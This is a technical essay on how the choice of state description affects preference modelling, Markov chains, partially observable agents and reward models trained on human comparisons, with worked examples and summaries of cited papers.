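Careful delivery is better than fast delivery because fast delivery exceeds the limit on average breakages. The preference reverses if a coin flip decides between each option and staying idle. On average, a coin flip between fast and idle delivers five parcels and breaks one, which is within the limit, while a coin flip between careful and idle delivers only two. This reversal violates the independence axiom, and recording more about each delivery wouldn't change that.

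A penalty for variance is more complicated. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the first reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent values a policy at its average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it is worth 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance, so it is worth 1 and is the better policy.

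Because the best choice depends on the first reward, Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to temporal indifference and suggest adding to the state. If the state includes the first reward, a reward function can make the opposite choice optimal. But a penalty for variance also violates independence. With a penalty of three times the variance, the agent prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1, but it prefers an even chance of 1 or 0, which it values at 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, to an even chance of 2 or 0, which it values at 1 − 3 = −2. Adding the first reward to the state can therefore make the agent's preferred policy optimal in this example, but it can't reproduce the agent's full ranking of gambles.

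Some goals distinguish between policies that produce the same histories. In another example from Abel and colleagues, the agent never reaches the right-hand state, and the only acceptable policy is one that would take action 1 there. Policies that differ only in what they would do in that state produce the same histories, so they receive the same total reward, however finely those histories are described. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce. That is reasonable for someone who cares about results. An engineer who worries that the agent might one day be moved to that state has a reason to care what it would do there, but then her model of the environment should include that possibility.

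### Recursion without addition

One can also keep the step-by-step evaluation and give up both kinds of addition. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) does this for a person who consumes something in each of a finite number of periods while the world changes at random. The world has the Markov property, but her tastes and attitude to risk may depend on everything that has happened to her and everything she has consumed.

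Her preferences in each period compare pairs, each consisting of a past history and a plan for the future. Haskell assumes that these preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that they agree with a given valuation of complete histories in the last period. There are three further axioms:

- Dynamic consistency: if one plan will be at least as good as another whatever happens next, and both involve the same consumption now, it is at least as good now.
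- Monotonicity: consuming more now is better if the future is equally good in every case.
- Separability: how she ranks risky futures doesn't depend on what she consumes now.

There is also a technical condition, which guarantees among other things that every risky future has an equally good riskless one. Given all this, the value of a plan after history h has the form

U(h, plan) = W(h, c, M(h, u₁, …, uₖ))

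Here c is her current consumption, and u₁ to uₖ are the values of the rest of the plan in each possible next state of the world. M turns these values into a single number, and W combines that number with c. In ordinary reinforcement learning, M is the average and W adds the current reward to γ times that average. In Haskell's theorem, M could instead be the lowest value, for someone who always plans for the worst.

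Because W and M may depend on the whole history, the formula by itself doesn't make the state smaller. Haskell therefore merges two histories if the world is in the same state after both, each plan has the same value after both, and these conditions still hold after any further step they share. This resembles the coarsest sufficient description in chess, with the values of plans in place of the rules of the game. Any other set of states that supports the same recursion is at least as fine, once states that no history leads to are removed. If a person's enjoyment of a meal depends on the past only through the most expensive meal she has ever had, the only memory she needs is that meal's price. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the memory will be small, because someone to whom every detail of the past matters needs the full history.

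Haskell also shows how to find a best plan by working backwards from the last period using only these states. This method requires the agent's options to depend only on the current state and to vary continuously with it. So if two histories leave the agent with the same preferences but different amounts of money, the state has to include the money too.

Dynamic consistency rules out some of the preferences that averaging rules out, including those of the earlier agent that subtracts three times the variance. Once that agent knows its first reward, no uncertainty remains, so it prefers a further 1 to a further 0 whatever the first reward was. Dynamic consistency then requires that, before the first reward is known, the agent rank always choosing 1 at least as high as choosing the opposite of the first reward. But the agent values always choosing 1 at 0.75 and choosing the opposite at 1.

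Haskell's construction also needs more than a record of choices. Merging two histories, such as a happy past and a traumatic one, requires knowing that a plan is equally good after both. A person has only one past in any given period, so no menu in that period lets her choose between following the plan after one past and following it after the other.

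## Leaky and unsuitable descriptions

Haskell's construction merges two histories only if the difference between them can no longer matter. Modellers can rarely check this in advance, so they often merge histories that they later need to separate. Programmers face a similar problem when they hide the details of one piece of software from another.

### Leaks in software and in states

The programmer Joel Spolsky described this problem in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002). One of his examples is TCP, a protocol that lets computers exchange data over the internet as if the connection were reliable. The network sometimes loses packets, the small pieces in which data travels, and TCP sends them again, so programs that use it can usually ignore the network. But if the network is so overloaded that only some packets get through, everything becomes very slow, and users notice a problem that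 TCP normally hides. Spolsky called this a leaky abstraction and proposed a law: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

*All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* quotes an objection that it is too dogmatic to say all abstractions leak. Software for calculating with very large whole numbers gives the same answers however the processor multiplies small ones, but its speed may depend on the processor. Whether an abstraction leaks therefore depends on what one wants from it. A slow TCP connection isn't a leak for someone who cares only whether a message arrives.

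A description of states is also an abstraction, and it is leaky if the details it omits affect the behaviour that the modeller wants to summarise. For example, describing a chess game only by the current board is leaky for a player who avoids repeating earlier positions, but not for a beginner who has never heard of the repetition rule.

A reply to Spolsky, *Leaky Abstractions* (2002), argues that an abstraction is an idea and cannot fail. If software doesn't carry out the idea, the software is wrong, and if it does but the result is still bad, the programmer picked the wrong idea. A description in terms of states only sorts histories, so apart from mistakes in recording, a leak can only be a bad choice of states for a particular purpose.

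To correct that choice, the modeller has to study the details she hoped to ignore. *Leaky abstractions* (Willison, 2002) quotes Spolsky making the same point about software: abstractions save programmers time working but not time learning, because programmers have to know what lies underneath to deal with a leak.

### Simple behaviour in the wrong variables

A description can also include everything that matters and still be a bad choice, because its variables make a simple process look complicated. Such a description is unsuitable. Suppose a machine takes a turn every four seconds, starting exactly at noon. It presses a red button on odd turns and a green button on even ones. The states record which button it presses together with one further fact:

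| Further fact in the state | Number of readings | Can a preference relation express the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| position of the second hand | 15 | no |
| positions of the minute and second hands | 900 | yes |
| date and time | a new one every turn | yes |
| whether the turn is odd or even | 2 | yes |

The second hand points straight up on turn 1, when the machine presses red, and again on turn 16, when it presses green, so a description that uses only the second hand is leaky. Adding the minute hand stops the leak. An hour contains 900 turns, an even number, so the two hands never show the same reading on both an odd turn and an even one. But the preference relation now needs 900 entries to describe a habit that needs only two.

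If the states are dates and times, the table never ends, like the table of timestamps for rock-paper-scissors. Here, a formula can turn the time into "odd" or "even". If the machine took its turns at irregular intervals, there might be no such formula, but a table that listed turns as odd or even would still need only two entries.

A leaky description needs another distinction, whereas an unsuitable one needs different variables. Adding the minute hand to the second hand fixes the leak but makes the table sixty times longer, and adding the date as well makes it endless. Replacing the clock with a record of whether each turn is odd or even fixes the leak and also shortens the table.

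### When it is safe to merge states

An exact test can determine whether merging states in a Markov chain causes a leak. A Markov chain is a process with the Markov property that moves between states by chance, without anyone choosing actions. Suppose a chain in state a moves to c with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays in a. From b, it moves to c with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays in b. Once in c, it stays there.

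Now merge a and b into one state, m. If the probability that the process is in a, given that it is in m, is α, then the probability that it moves to c next is

0.9α + 0.1(1 − α) = 0.1 + 0.8α

The probability of moving from m to c can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and it changes over time. If the process starts in a or b with equal probability, the probability of moving to c is 0.5 at the first step. If the process is still in m after that, it is probably in b, since 90% of the runs that started in a have already left. The probability of moving to c then falls to 0.18 at the second step and about 0.11 at the third. An observer who sees only m might conclude that the process slows down with age, although the probabilities in a and b never change.

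The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the condition that rules this out. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability of moving from state i to state j. For every pair of classes A and B in the merged description, including the case where A and B are the same, the sum

Σ pᵢⱼ over all j in B

must be the same for every i in A. The chain is then lumpable, and these sums are the transition probabilities between the merged states. In the example, the sum for the class containing only c is 0.9 from a but 0.1 from b, so the condition fails.

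The condition allows merged states to differ in ways that the description ignores. Suppose a and b each lead to c with probability 0.5. In addition, a leads to d with probability 0.3 and to e with probability 0.2, while b leads to d with probability 0.1 and to e with probability 0.4. Merging a and b is unsafe if d and e are separate states. It is safe if d and e form one class, because a and b then both lead to that class with probability 0.5, as long as d and e satisfy the condition too.

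A coarser description can have the Markov property when a finer one lacks it, even though the finer one can express every preference that the coarser one can. The coarsest description always has the Markov property, because its only state leads to itself with probability 1, but it predicts nothing of interest.

Kemeny and Snell's condition makes merging safe however the process starts. Peng (1996) discusses weakly lumpable chains, for which merging is safe from some starting distributions but not from others. The chain with a, b and c is an example. If every run starts in a, the process leaves m with probability 0.9 at each step, so merging a and b does no harm. Someone who studied only such runs would find no leak and would not expect runs that start in b to behave differently.

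When an agent chooses actions, the condition has to hold for each action separately. Like the Markov property, the condition constrains only the environment, so the modeller also has to check that the agent chooses the same way in the states being merged.

### Acting without knowing the state

An agent can also have a leaky description of its own situation. For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor with three squares and an exit beyond the third. It starts on square 1 and can press "left" or "right". On squares 1 and 3 the buttons work normally, except that pressing "left" on square 1 leaves it where it is. On square 2 they are reversed. The squares look identical to the robot, and it has no memory.

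If the robot always presses "right", it goes back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever. If it always presses "left", it never leaves square 1. But if it presses "right" with some probability p between 0 and 1, it will eventually get out. Let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be the average number of moves it still needs from each square. Then

T₁ = 1 + pT₂ + (1 − p)T₁

T₂ = 1 + pT₁ + (1 − p)T₃

T₃ = 1 + (1 − p)T₂

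Solving these for the starting square gives

T₁ = (4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p))

Choosing each move with a fair coin takes 12 moves on average. The best value of p, 2 − √2 (about 0.59), reduces the average to about 11.7. A robot that could see which square it was on would press "right", "left", "right" and leave in three moves. A robot that could only count its moves could do the same, because it always starts on square 1 and nothing in the corridor happens by chance.

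The effect can be much larger than this. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, describe an agent that moves between two places that look the same. In each place, one action earns a reward of R and takes the agent to the other place, while the other action costs R and leaves it where it is. The action that pays in one place is the one that costs in the other. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

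| Policy | Rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| always the same action | at best 1 once, then −1 forever | at best −8 |
| toss a fair coin each time | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| alternate between the actions | at worst −1 once, then 1 forever | at worst 8 |
| see the place and act accordingly | 1 every time | 10 |

The gaps between these totals grow without limit as R increases. Singh and colleagues conclude that performance need not decline gradually as a description gets worse, since confusing just two states can lower it by an arbitrarily large amount. The coin helps, but it doesn't make up for the missing information. Alternating does better than the coin, but the agent must remember its last action or count its turns.

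They compare this with games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A rock-paper-scissors player doesn't know what her opponent is about to do, so the opponent's move is a hidden state, and her best strategy is random for the same reason as the robot's.

An observer could easily misjudge the corridor robot. Under the definition that Thornley and colleagues use, the robot lacks a preference between the buttons because it chooses between them at random. Adding the square to the observer's states wouldn't change this, because the robot makes the same random choice on every square. Yet a robot built to leave the corridor quickly chooses at random because it can't tell the squares apart. If it could, it would have a firm preference on each one.

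Missing states can also mislead an agent that is only learning how good its situation is. In one common method, temporal-difference learning, the agent adjusts its estimate for the current state towards the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the next state. Singh and colleagues give an example, which they credit to Sutton, in which two doors lead to hallways that look the same. The hallway behind the first door always gives a reward of 2, and the one behind the second gives none. An agent that uses both doors equally often and doesn't discount future rewards learns a single value of 1 for the two hallways, so it also values each door at 1. If it instead averaged the total reward it received after going through each door, it would correctly value the first at 2 and the second at 0.

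Leaky states are sometimes less harmful. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, policies without memory do fairly well in many such problems. However, Michael Littman proved that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The alternative is to estimate the hidden state from what the agent has seen before, which Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, call "notoriously expensive".

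### Pooling people who want different things

Leaks also affect preferences that researchers infer from human choices. Companies that train chatbots often show people two answers to a question and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. The reward model receives the question and the answer, but usually no information about who made the comparison or by what standard. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such unseen variables "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

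The usual method assumes that people choose answer x over answer y with probability

e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y))

where u is the score, and finds the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely. If people disagree because they want different things, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that adds up how often each option wins against each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up.

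The scores follow the Borda count because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its number of wins in the data. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so answers with more actual wins must have higher scores.

The result can differ from a ranking by average value. In this example, adapted from one of the paper's proofs, ten people judge three answers. The numbers show how much each answer is worth to them.

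| Answer | Six people | Three people | One person | Average | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 13 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Six people prefer A to both B and C, which gives A 12 wins. Four people prefer B to A and nine prefer B to C, which gives B 13 wins. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although A is worth more than twice as much on average and most people prefer it to either alternative.

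Removing C reverses the order of A and B, since A then wins by six to four. So the ranking of two answers depends on which others are in the data. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the six who like A claim to prefer C to B, A comes first with the same 12 wins, while B falls to 7 and C rises to 11.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes more generally that every method of training on preferences amounts to a rule for making collective decisions, and that none is neutral between values. It stresses that the usual method can miss a Condorcet winner, an option like A that beats every other head to head. It also cites Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig's objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can give a vast range of answers and changes while researchers collect the data. The theorem is therefore an idealisation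 of how companies train chatbots.

Hidden context doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank answers by average value if the variation from hidden context is independent across answers and has the same distribution for each, provided that distribution meets a mild condition. Ordinary errors of judgement may meet these conditions, but conflicting aims often don't, because people may agree about one answer and be sharply divided over another.

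No method can recover average values from comparisons alone. Suppose answer X is worth 0 to everyone, while answer Y is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest. Y is better by 1 on average. If Y is instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the rest, it is worse by 1 on average. The same people choose Y in both cases, so recording who made each choice wouldn't help. Researchers would have to find out how strongly each person prefers one answer to the other.

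### An experiment with two standards

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether they could detect hidden context in a dataset of human comparisons between chatbot responses that Anthropic had published. Raters had judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The group's method gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. If much of the variation in scores comes from these ranges, and little from differences between responses, something outside the responses is probably affecting the judgements.

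The group also trained ordinary reward models on the same comparisons and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair contained one safe response and one unsafe one.

| Comparisons used | Variation that the responses account for | Ordinary model prefers the unsafe response | Ordinary model agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
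| helpfulness only | 89% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| harmlessness only | 77% | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| both together | 53% | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The share of variation fell sharply when the two standards were combined, even though the method had no information about which standard applied to which pair. A second version of the method gave lower shares (63%, 53% and 41%) in the same order. The size of the share therefore means little by itself, and the evidence for hidden context is the drop.

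A range of scores also lets a model be cautious about responses that people judge differently under different standards. The second version preferred the unsafe response 32.1% of the time when it ranked responses by their average score, but 13.4% of the time when it used a score near the bottom of each range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

The group deliberately made the leak larger for this experiment. In the original data, most harmful requests came from the harmlessness comparisons, so a reward model could infer the standard from the request, and a variable doesn't have to be in the state if something else there reveals it. To remove this clue, the group had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time. Because the group enlarged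 the leak, the experiment shows that the method can detect a large leak, but not how large the leak was in the original data.

### Signs of a leak

An observer can look for evidence that a description omits something without knowing what it omits. The most obvious sign is that the agent makes different choices when the recorded states are the same. But the agent may do this because it is willing to take either option, or because it chooses at random, as the corridor robot does, and not because it responds to something the observer has overlooked. The absence of conflicting choices is also weak evidence that nothing is missing if states rarely recur, as when they include the date and time.

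Earlier states may also help to predict what happens next. In the example with a, b and c, the process moves from m to c half the time at the first step but only 18% of the time after one step in m. The chance changes because the earlier step is a clue to whether the process is in a or b, which m leaves out, so the process need not have a memory. Nor does the change show that an agent's choices depend on the past, because the leak may be in the description of the environment. An agent's choices may also depend on the past, as the commuter's do, even when the environment shows no leak. An observer who tries many variables will find some that seem to help by luck. On average, one in 20 irrelevant variables will pass a statistical test at the usual 5% level.

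Some leaks appear only when a ranking that worked in one setting fails in another. Suppose a company asks ten new people to judge the three answers, and the groups that had six, three and one members now have three, six and one. B has 16 wins, C has 8 and A has 6, so A falls from second place to last although each group's values are unchanged. The company can't infer a leak from this alone. People might have changed their minds, or the first ranking might have reflected chance in a small sample. In other cases, the new setting may offer options the agent has never had to compare. Returning to the original setting can help, because if the old choices come back, a lasting change of mind is less likely.

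The best test is to keep the recorded state fixed and change the suspected variable. An observer can test the academic's past trades by making her the same final offer with and without them. If her choice differs between the two cases every time the observer repeats the comparison, the past trades or something that varied with them affects it. If her choice stays the same, her past trades don't matter for that offer, but they may matter for others, and the description may still omit something else.

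## How fine a description should be

Adding variables can stop a leak, but each one makes an observation apply to fewer situations. Suppose a chess program can capture a bishop or a pawn, and it captures the bishop. If the states include the full list of moves so far, an observer learns only that the program takes the bishop after exactly those moves. This helps her predict a later game only if it begins with the same moves.

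### What one capture shows

To learn more from the capture, the observer has to assume that some details don't matter.

| She assumes that | She can conclude that the program |
|---|---|
| every detail may matter | takes the bishop after exactly these moves |
| earlier moves don't matter | takes the bishop whenever this position arises |
| the placement of the pieces doesn't matter either | takes a bishop rather than a pawn in every position |

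Each row merges states that the row above keeps apart, so she can draw conclusions about more games from the same capture. But each assumption may be false. The rules of chess partly support ignoring earlier moves here, because neither capture can repeat an earlier position. The program may still respond to earlier moves, for instance by reusing results stored during earlier searches.

Ignoring the placement of the pieces is much riskier. If a pawn defends the bishop, a queen that takes the bishop is lost in return. Capturing a pawn can also be more urgent if that pawn is about to become a queen. A strong program will therefore sometimes take the pawn, and a single such capture disproves the observer's general conclusion.

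If she knows how the program works, she may be able to tell which assumptions are safe. If it receives only the current position and stores nothing between moves, earlier moves can affect its choice only through the current position. But if the program is a large neural network, even its designers may not know which features of a position affect its choices.

### Fit against flexibility

A coarse description may fail to fit the data, while a very fine one would have fitted any data. The economist Reinhard Selten, in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, weighs the two against each other by subtraction:

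m = r − a

The hit rate r is the share of observations that a theory predicts correctly. The area a is the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) applies these measures to choices from menus. There, r is the share of human subjects whose choices a model explains perfectly, and a is the share of computer-generated subjects whose choices it explains.

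Suppose a person chooses between red, yellow and green shirts, two colours at a time, and faces all three pairs once at the weekend and once on a weekday. That makes six choices, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible records. If the states are colours, only six of these records fit a strict ranking. If the states also include whether it is the weekend, the person can have one ranking for weekends and another for weekdays, which allows 6 × 6 = 36 records. If each occasion is a separate state, all 64 are allowed.

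Now suppose a single ranking of colours fits four of the 20 people, while a pair of rankings fits 17. The table's last column shows a third score, compression gain.

| The states record | r | a | r − a | r ÷ a | Compression gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 2.13 | −0.26 |
| colour, and weekend or weekday | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.51 | −0.01 |
| colour and occasion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

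The middle description scores highest on Selten's measure because of the particular variable it adds. Suppose someone recorded whether it was raining instead, and each pair of colours came up once in the rain and once when it was dry. This description would also allow 36 records, but if it fitted only five people, r − a would be 0.25 − 0.56 = −0.31.

*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) reviews Selten's reasons for subtracting a from r instead of dividing r by a. If a theorist knew the probability of every outcome and wanted to maximise the expected value of r − a, she would predict exactly the outcomes with above-average probability. To maximise r ÷ a, she would predict only the most likely outcome, which Selten considered too restrictive. In the example, the ratio favours the description by colour alone.

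Cueva proposes the compression gain, which treats a theory as a code for recording the data. If there are N possible outcomes and the theory allows A of them, the gain is

g = r − ln(A + (N − A)/N) / ln N

A gain of 0.1 means that the average record is 10% shorter than it would be under a code that treats all outcomes alike. Neither of the two coarser descriptions of the shirts shortens the record, so by this score the observer may as well list every choice. Cueva finds a similar pattern in data from a prisoner's dilemma experiment, where the best theory of this type has a positive r − a but a negative gain. The best description of the same 20 people is therefore different under each of the three scores. An observer has to decide how to trade fit against flexibility before she can use the data to find the best description.

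Selten's area also shows how quickly a more detailed description can leave a theory with little to rule out. Crawford and Tian (2026) measure it in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* for the theory that shoppers maximise utility. A shopper contradicts this theory if her purchases imply a circle of preferences, at least one of them strict. In an example with two sets of prices, about 82% of the possible pairs of purchases are consistent with the theory when there are two goods, and about 95% when there are three.

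Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, assuming that relative prices stay within fixed bounds and keep varying between goods. Every circle must include at least one basket that would have been affordable on another occasion, even though prices on that occasion were higher on average relative to income. To buy such a basket, the shopper must spend heavily on the goods that were relatively cheap then. When there are many goods, almost every way of dividing a budget spreads it too evenly for this. A researcher who splits "food" into hundreds of products may therefore find that nearly any shopper looks rational. Crawford and Tian show that possible remedies slow this loss of content but don't eliminate it.

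### Completeness and restrictiveness

Selten's measure treats a near miss like any other miss, and a researcher can compute the area only by knowing exactly which outcomes the theory allows. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) measure approximate fit instead. They compare a model with a naive rule, such as predicting that players in a game choose every move equally often.

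Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over the naive rule that the model achieves on real data:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

If the naive rule has an error of 0.25, the model 0.09 and the best possible rule 0.05, completeness is 0.16/0.20, or 80%.

Restrictiveness measures how poorly a model fits randomly generated data. The researcher fits the model to many such data sets and, for each one, divides the fitted model's distance from the data by the naive rule's distance from the data. Restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. A model that could fit every data set perfectly would score 0, and one that never improved on the naive rule would score 1.

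Fudenberg and colleagues apply both measures to cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities when they value gambles. A version with three adjustable parameters predicts people's average valuations of 50 lotteries almost as well as any rule could. But it also fits random valuations quite well, as long as they never rank a clearly worse lottery above a better one, so its success on the real data is weaker evidence than it seems. A version with only the two parameters that distort probabilities predicts nearly as well and is substantially more restrictive.

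The number of parameters is a poor guide to flexibility. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) cites restrictiveness values from 0.28 to 0.92 for versions of two theories of risky choice, and versions with the same number of parameters differ widely. Cueva simulated choices from expected utility theory and from a rival theory, each with two parameters. When the choices came from expected utility theory, two standard criteria that penalise parameters identified it only 48% of the time, because the rival theory could also fit those choices. A criterion that directly penalises flexibility identified it 99% of the time.

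According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), adding a free parameter improves completeness and reduces restrictiveness. Refining a description has a similar effect. It keeps all the behaviour the model could already express, so it can't worsen the best fit or make the model more restrictive. Cueva objects that the two measures don't settle the most common choice, because they don't determine how much restrictiveness to give up for a given gain in completeness. The researcher also has to choose which invented data to use. Fudenberg and colleagues base that choice on intuition and prior knowledge, and they recommend trying several alternatives.

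### What a reward model discards and what it cannot fit

A reward model for a chatbot turns a question and an answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then computes a score from that list. The representation serves as a description of the answer, and two answers with the same representation must get the same score. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue that a richer representation can also have a drawback, though engineers might expect it to be better.

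They assume that each person has a utility for every answer and chooses between two answers with some random error. Let p be the average probability that people prefer the first answer of a pair to the second. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the representation can't distinguish from this one, and let q be the probability that the scores predict. The extra loss from predicting q when the true probability is p is

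D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Dong and colleagues prove that, averaged over random pairs of answers,

excess loss = average of D(p‖p̃) + average of D(p̃‖q)

Excess loss is the loss above that of a prediction that uses the true p for every pair. The first term is the information that the representation discards by merging answers. With the best scores, the second term is the remaining excess loss, which no single score on that representation can remove.

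The split is exact because p̃ and q are the same for all pairs that the representation merges. For any one pair,

D(p‖q) − D(p‖p̃) = p ln(p̃/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p̃)/(1 − q))

Averaging the right-hand side over the merged pairs replaces p by its average p̃, and the result is D(p̃‖q).

In their example, answer A beats B in 2/3 of comparisons, B beats C in 2/3, and C beats A in 2/3. Three equal groups of people can produce these rates if one group ranks the answers A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle comes from pooling their preferences.

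If the representation separates all three answers, it discards nothing. To fit a win rate of 2/3, the winner's score must be higher by ln 2. Three such differences around the cycle would add up to 3 ln 2, but score differences around any cycle add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 1/2 for every pair. Its error is D(2/3‖1/2) ≈ 0.057 nats for each pair of different answers. Dong and colleagues draw the two answers independently, so a third of the pairs contain the same answer twice and add no error. The average error over all pairs is therefore 0.038 nats.

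Suppose the representation merges A and C. A beats B in 2/3 of comparisons and C beats B in 1/3, so the merged class beats B half the time. Giving the merged class and B equal scores fits this rate exactly.

| Representation | Discarded | What no score can fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| A and C merged | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |

Distinguishing A from C moves the loss from one part to the other and leaves the total unchanged.

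For the general case, Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2)P

Here e is the average of (p − p̃)², and P is the weighted share of random triples of answers that form a cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability at least 1/2 + δ. Each triple is weighted by the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among its three pairs. The symbol ℓ stands for ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). When a representation becomes finer, e can't rise. P may go up or down, but a lower bound on P can't fall.

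These bounds don't show which representation is better. With δ = 1/6, the bound for the three answers is about 0.037 when A and C are merged and 0.012 when all three are separate, although the actual loss is 0.038 in both cases.

### The experiments

Dong and colleagues tested the trade-off on artificial data and on three sets of human judgements: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi), and comparisons of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). In the artificial data, several types of people shared some tastes and disagreed in a way that could produce cycles. Each item had a binary code, and a representation of size d kept the first d digits. For the human data, the researchers used language models that turn text into lists of numbers.

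As the representations grew, the loss from what they discarded fell, and the loss from what the scores failed to fit rose. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the best size depends on the data.

They also consider training the representation and the reward together over several rounds, with high-scoring answers becoming more common after each. They prove that neither e nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from round to round. The process can settle only when the reward gives the same score to every answer still in use, since otherwise the mix of answers keeps changing. In a ten-round run on artificial data, the total loss rose.

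### Where a best intermediate size could come from

If each representation refines the previous one and the scores are fitted as well as possible, a finer representation can't increase the loss. It determines the coarser one, so the model can still compute the old scores and get the old loss. The trade-off alone therefore can't make an intermediate size best. If the total loss rises, the cause must be something else, such as a restriction on the scores, too little data or imperfect fitting.

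When scores are restricted, a coarser description can express a preference that a finer one can't. The lower bound applies only to scores whose prediction for each pair is no further from 1/2 than p̃ is. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but what it rules out depends on the representation. Suppose half the people like answer B best, the other half like it least, and 90% prefer A to C. A then beats B half the time, and B beats C half the time. If the representation keeps all three answers separate, the condition requires A and B to have equal scores, and B and C as well, so A and C must also tie even though 90% of people prefer A. If the representation merges A and B, the merged class beats C 70% of the time, and the condition allows the scores to reflect that.

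| Representation | Lowest loss with any scores | Lowest loss with permitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| all merged | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| A and B merged | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| all separate | 0.033 | 0.082 |

The middle representation is best if the restriction applies; otherwise the finest one is. Dong and colleagues describe a fitting procedure without this restriction, so the restriction probably doesn't explain their experiments.

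Limited data can also favour a coarser representation. Suppose two answers are equally popular and only four people compare them. The vote is a tie with probability 3/8 and three to one with probability 1/2. After a three-to-one vote, a model that separates the answers predicts 3/4 for future comparisons, while a model that merges them predicts 1/2, which is correct. The first model's expected loss is about 0.14 nats higher per comparison. The observer of the chess program also gains from merging positions because she has so few captures to learn from. But Dong and colleagues fitted the scores directly to the pooled win rates and measured the loss on the human data using each full dataset. The procedure they describe has no separate test data for detecting overfitting.

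That leaves imperfect fitting as the most likely cause of an intermediate minimum in their reward models. They used gradient descent, which improves the scores in small steps, and made the steps smaller over time. The fitting may stop before it reaches the best scores, and splitting groups can slow it down. If people like a group's two answers equally, splitting the group gives each answer half the group's weight in the average loss. Each new score then has half the gradient and moves about half as far in the first steps. If the fitting ends early, the finer representation has a higher loss even though its best scores are just as good. Random error in the estimates might also contribute.

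Dong and colleagues report similar curves for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The chatbot's own probabilities imply a score for each answer. They kept the chatbot fixed and averaged these scores within each class of merged answers. Suppose two equally popular answers have implied scores of 1 and −1. If the representation merges them, both score 0, and the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 1/2, which is correct. If it separates them, the prediction is 0.88, which raises the expected loss by 0.43 nats. The loss rises because they didn't refit the scores, so these curves don't show the lowest loss that each representation allows.

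Larger samples and longer fitting would help distinguish these explanations. If too little data makes large representations worse, more comparisons should increase the best size. If the scores are far from their best values, longer fitting should remove the minimum even with the same data.

### When added detail removes a cycle

In the example with A, B and C, a finer representation exposes a cycle. In other cases, a finer one removes it. Suppose everyone ranks nine answers in the same order, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and the representation records only their style:

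- formal: answers 2, 4 and 9
- friendly: answers 1, 6 and 8
- brief: answers 3, 5 and 7

A random formal answer beats a random friendly one in five of the nine possible pairings. Friendly answers beat brief ones at the same rate, and brief answers beat formal ones at the same rate, so the styles form a cycle even though nobody disagrees. No score for styles can fit these win rates, which adds about 0.004 nats to the loss. If the representation separates the nine answers, one score for each can predict every comparison as accurately as we like. Both parts of the loss then fall. This is compatible with the theorem, which only requires the lower bounds to move in opposite directions.

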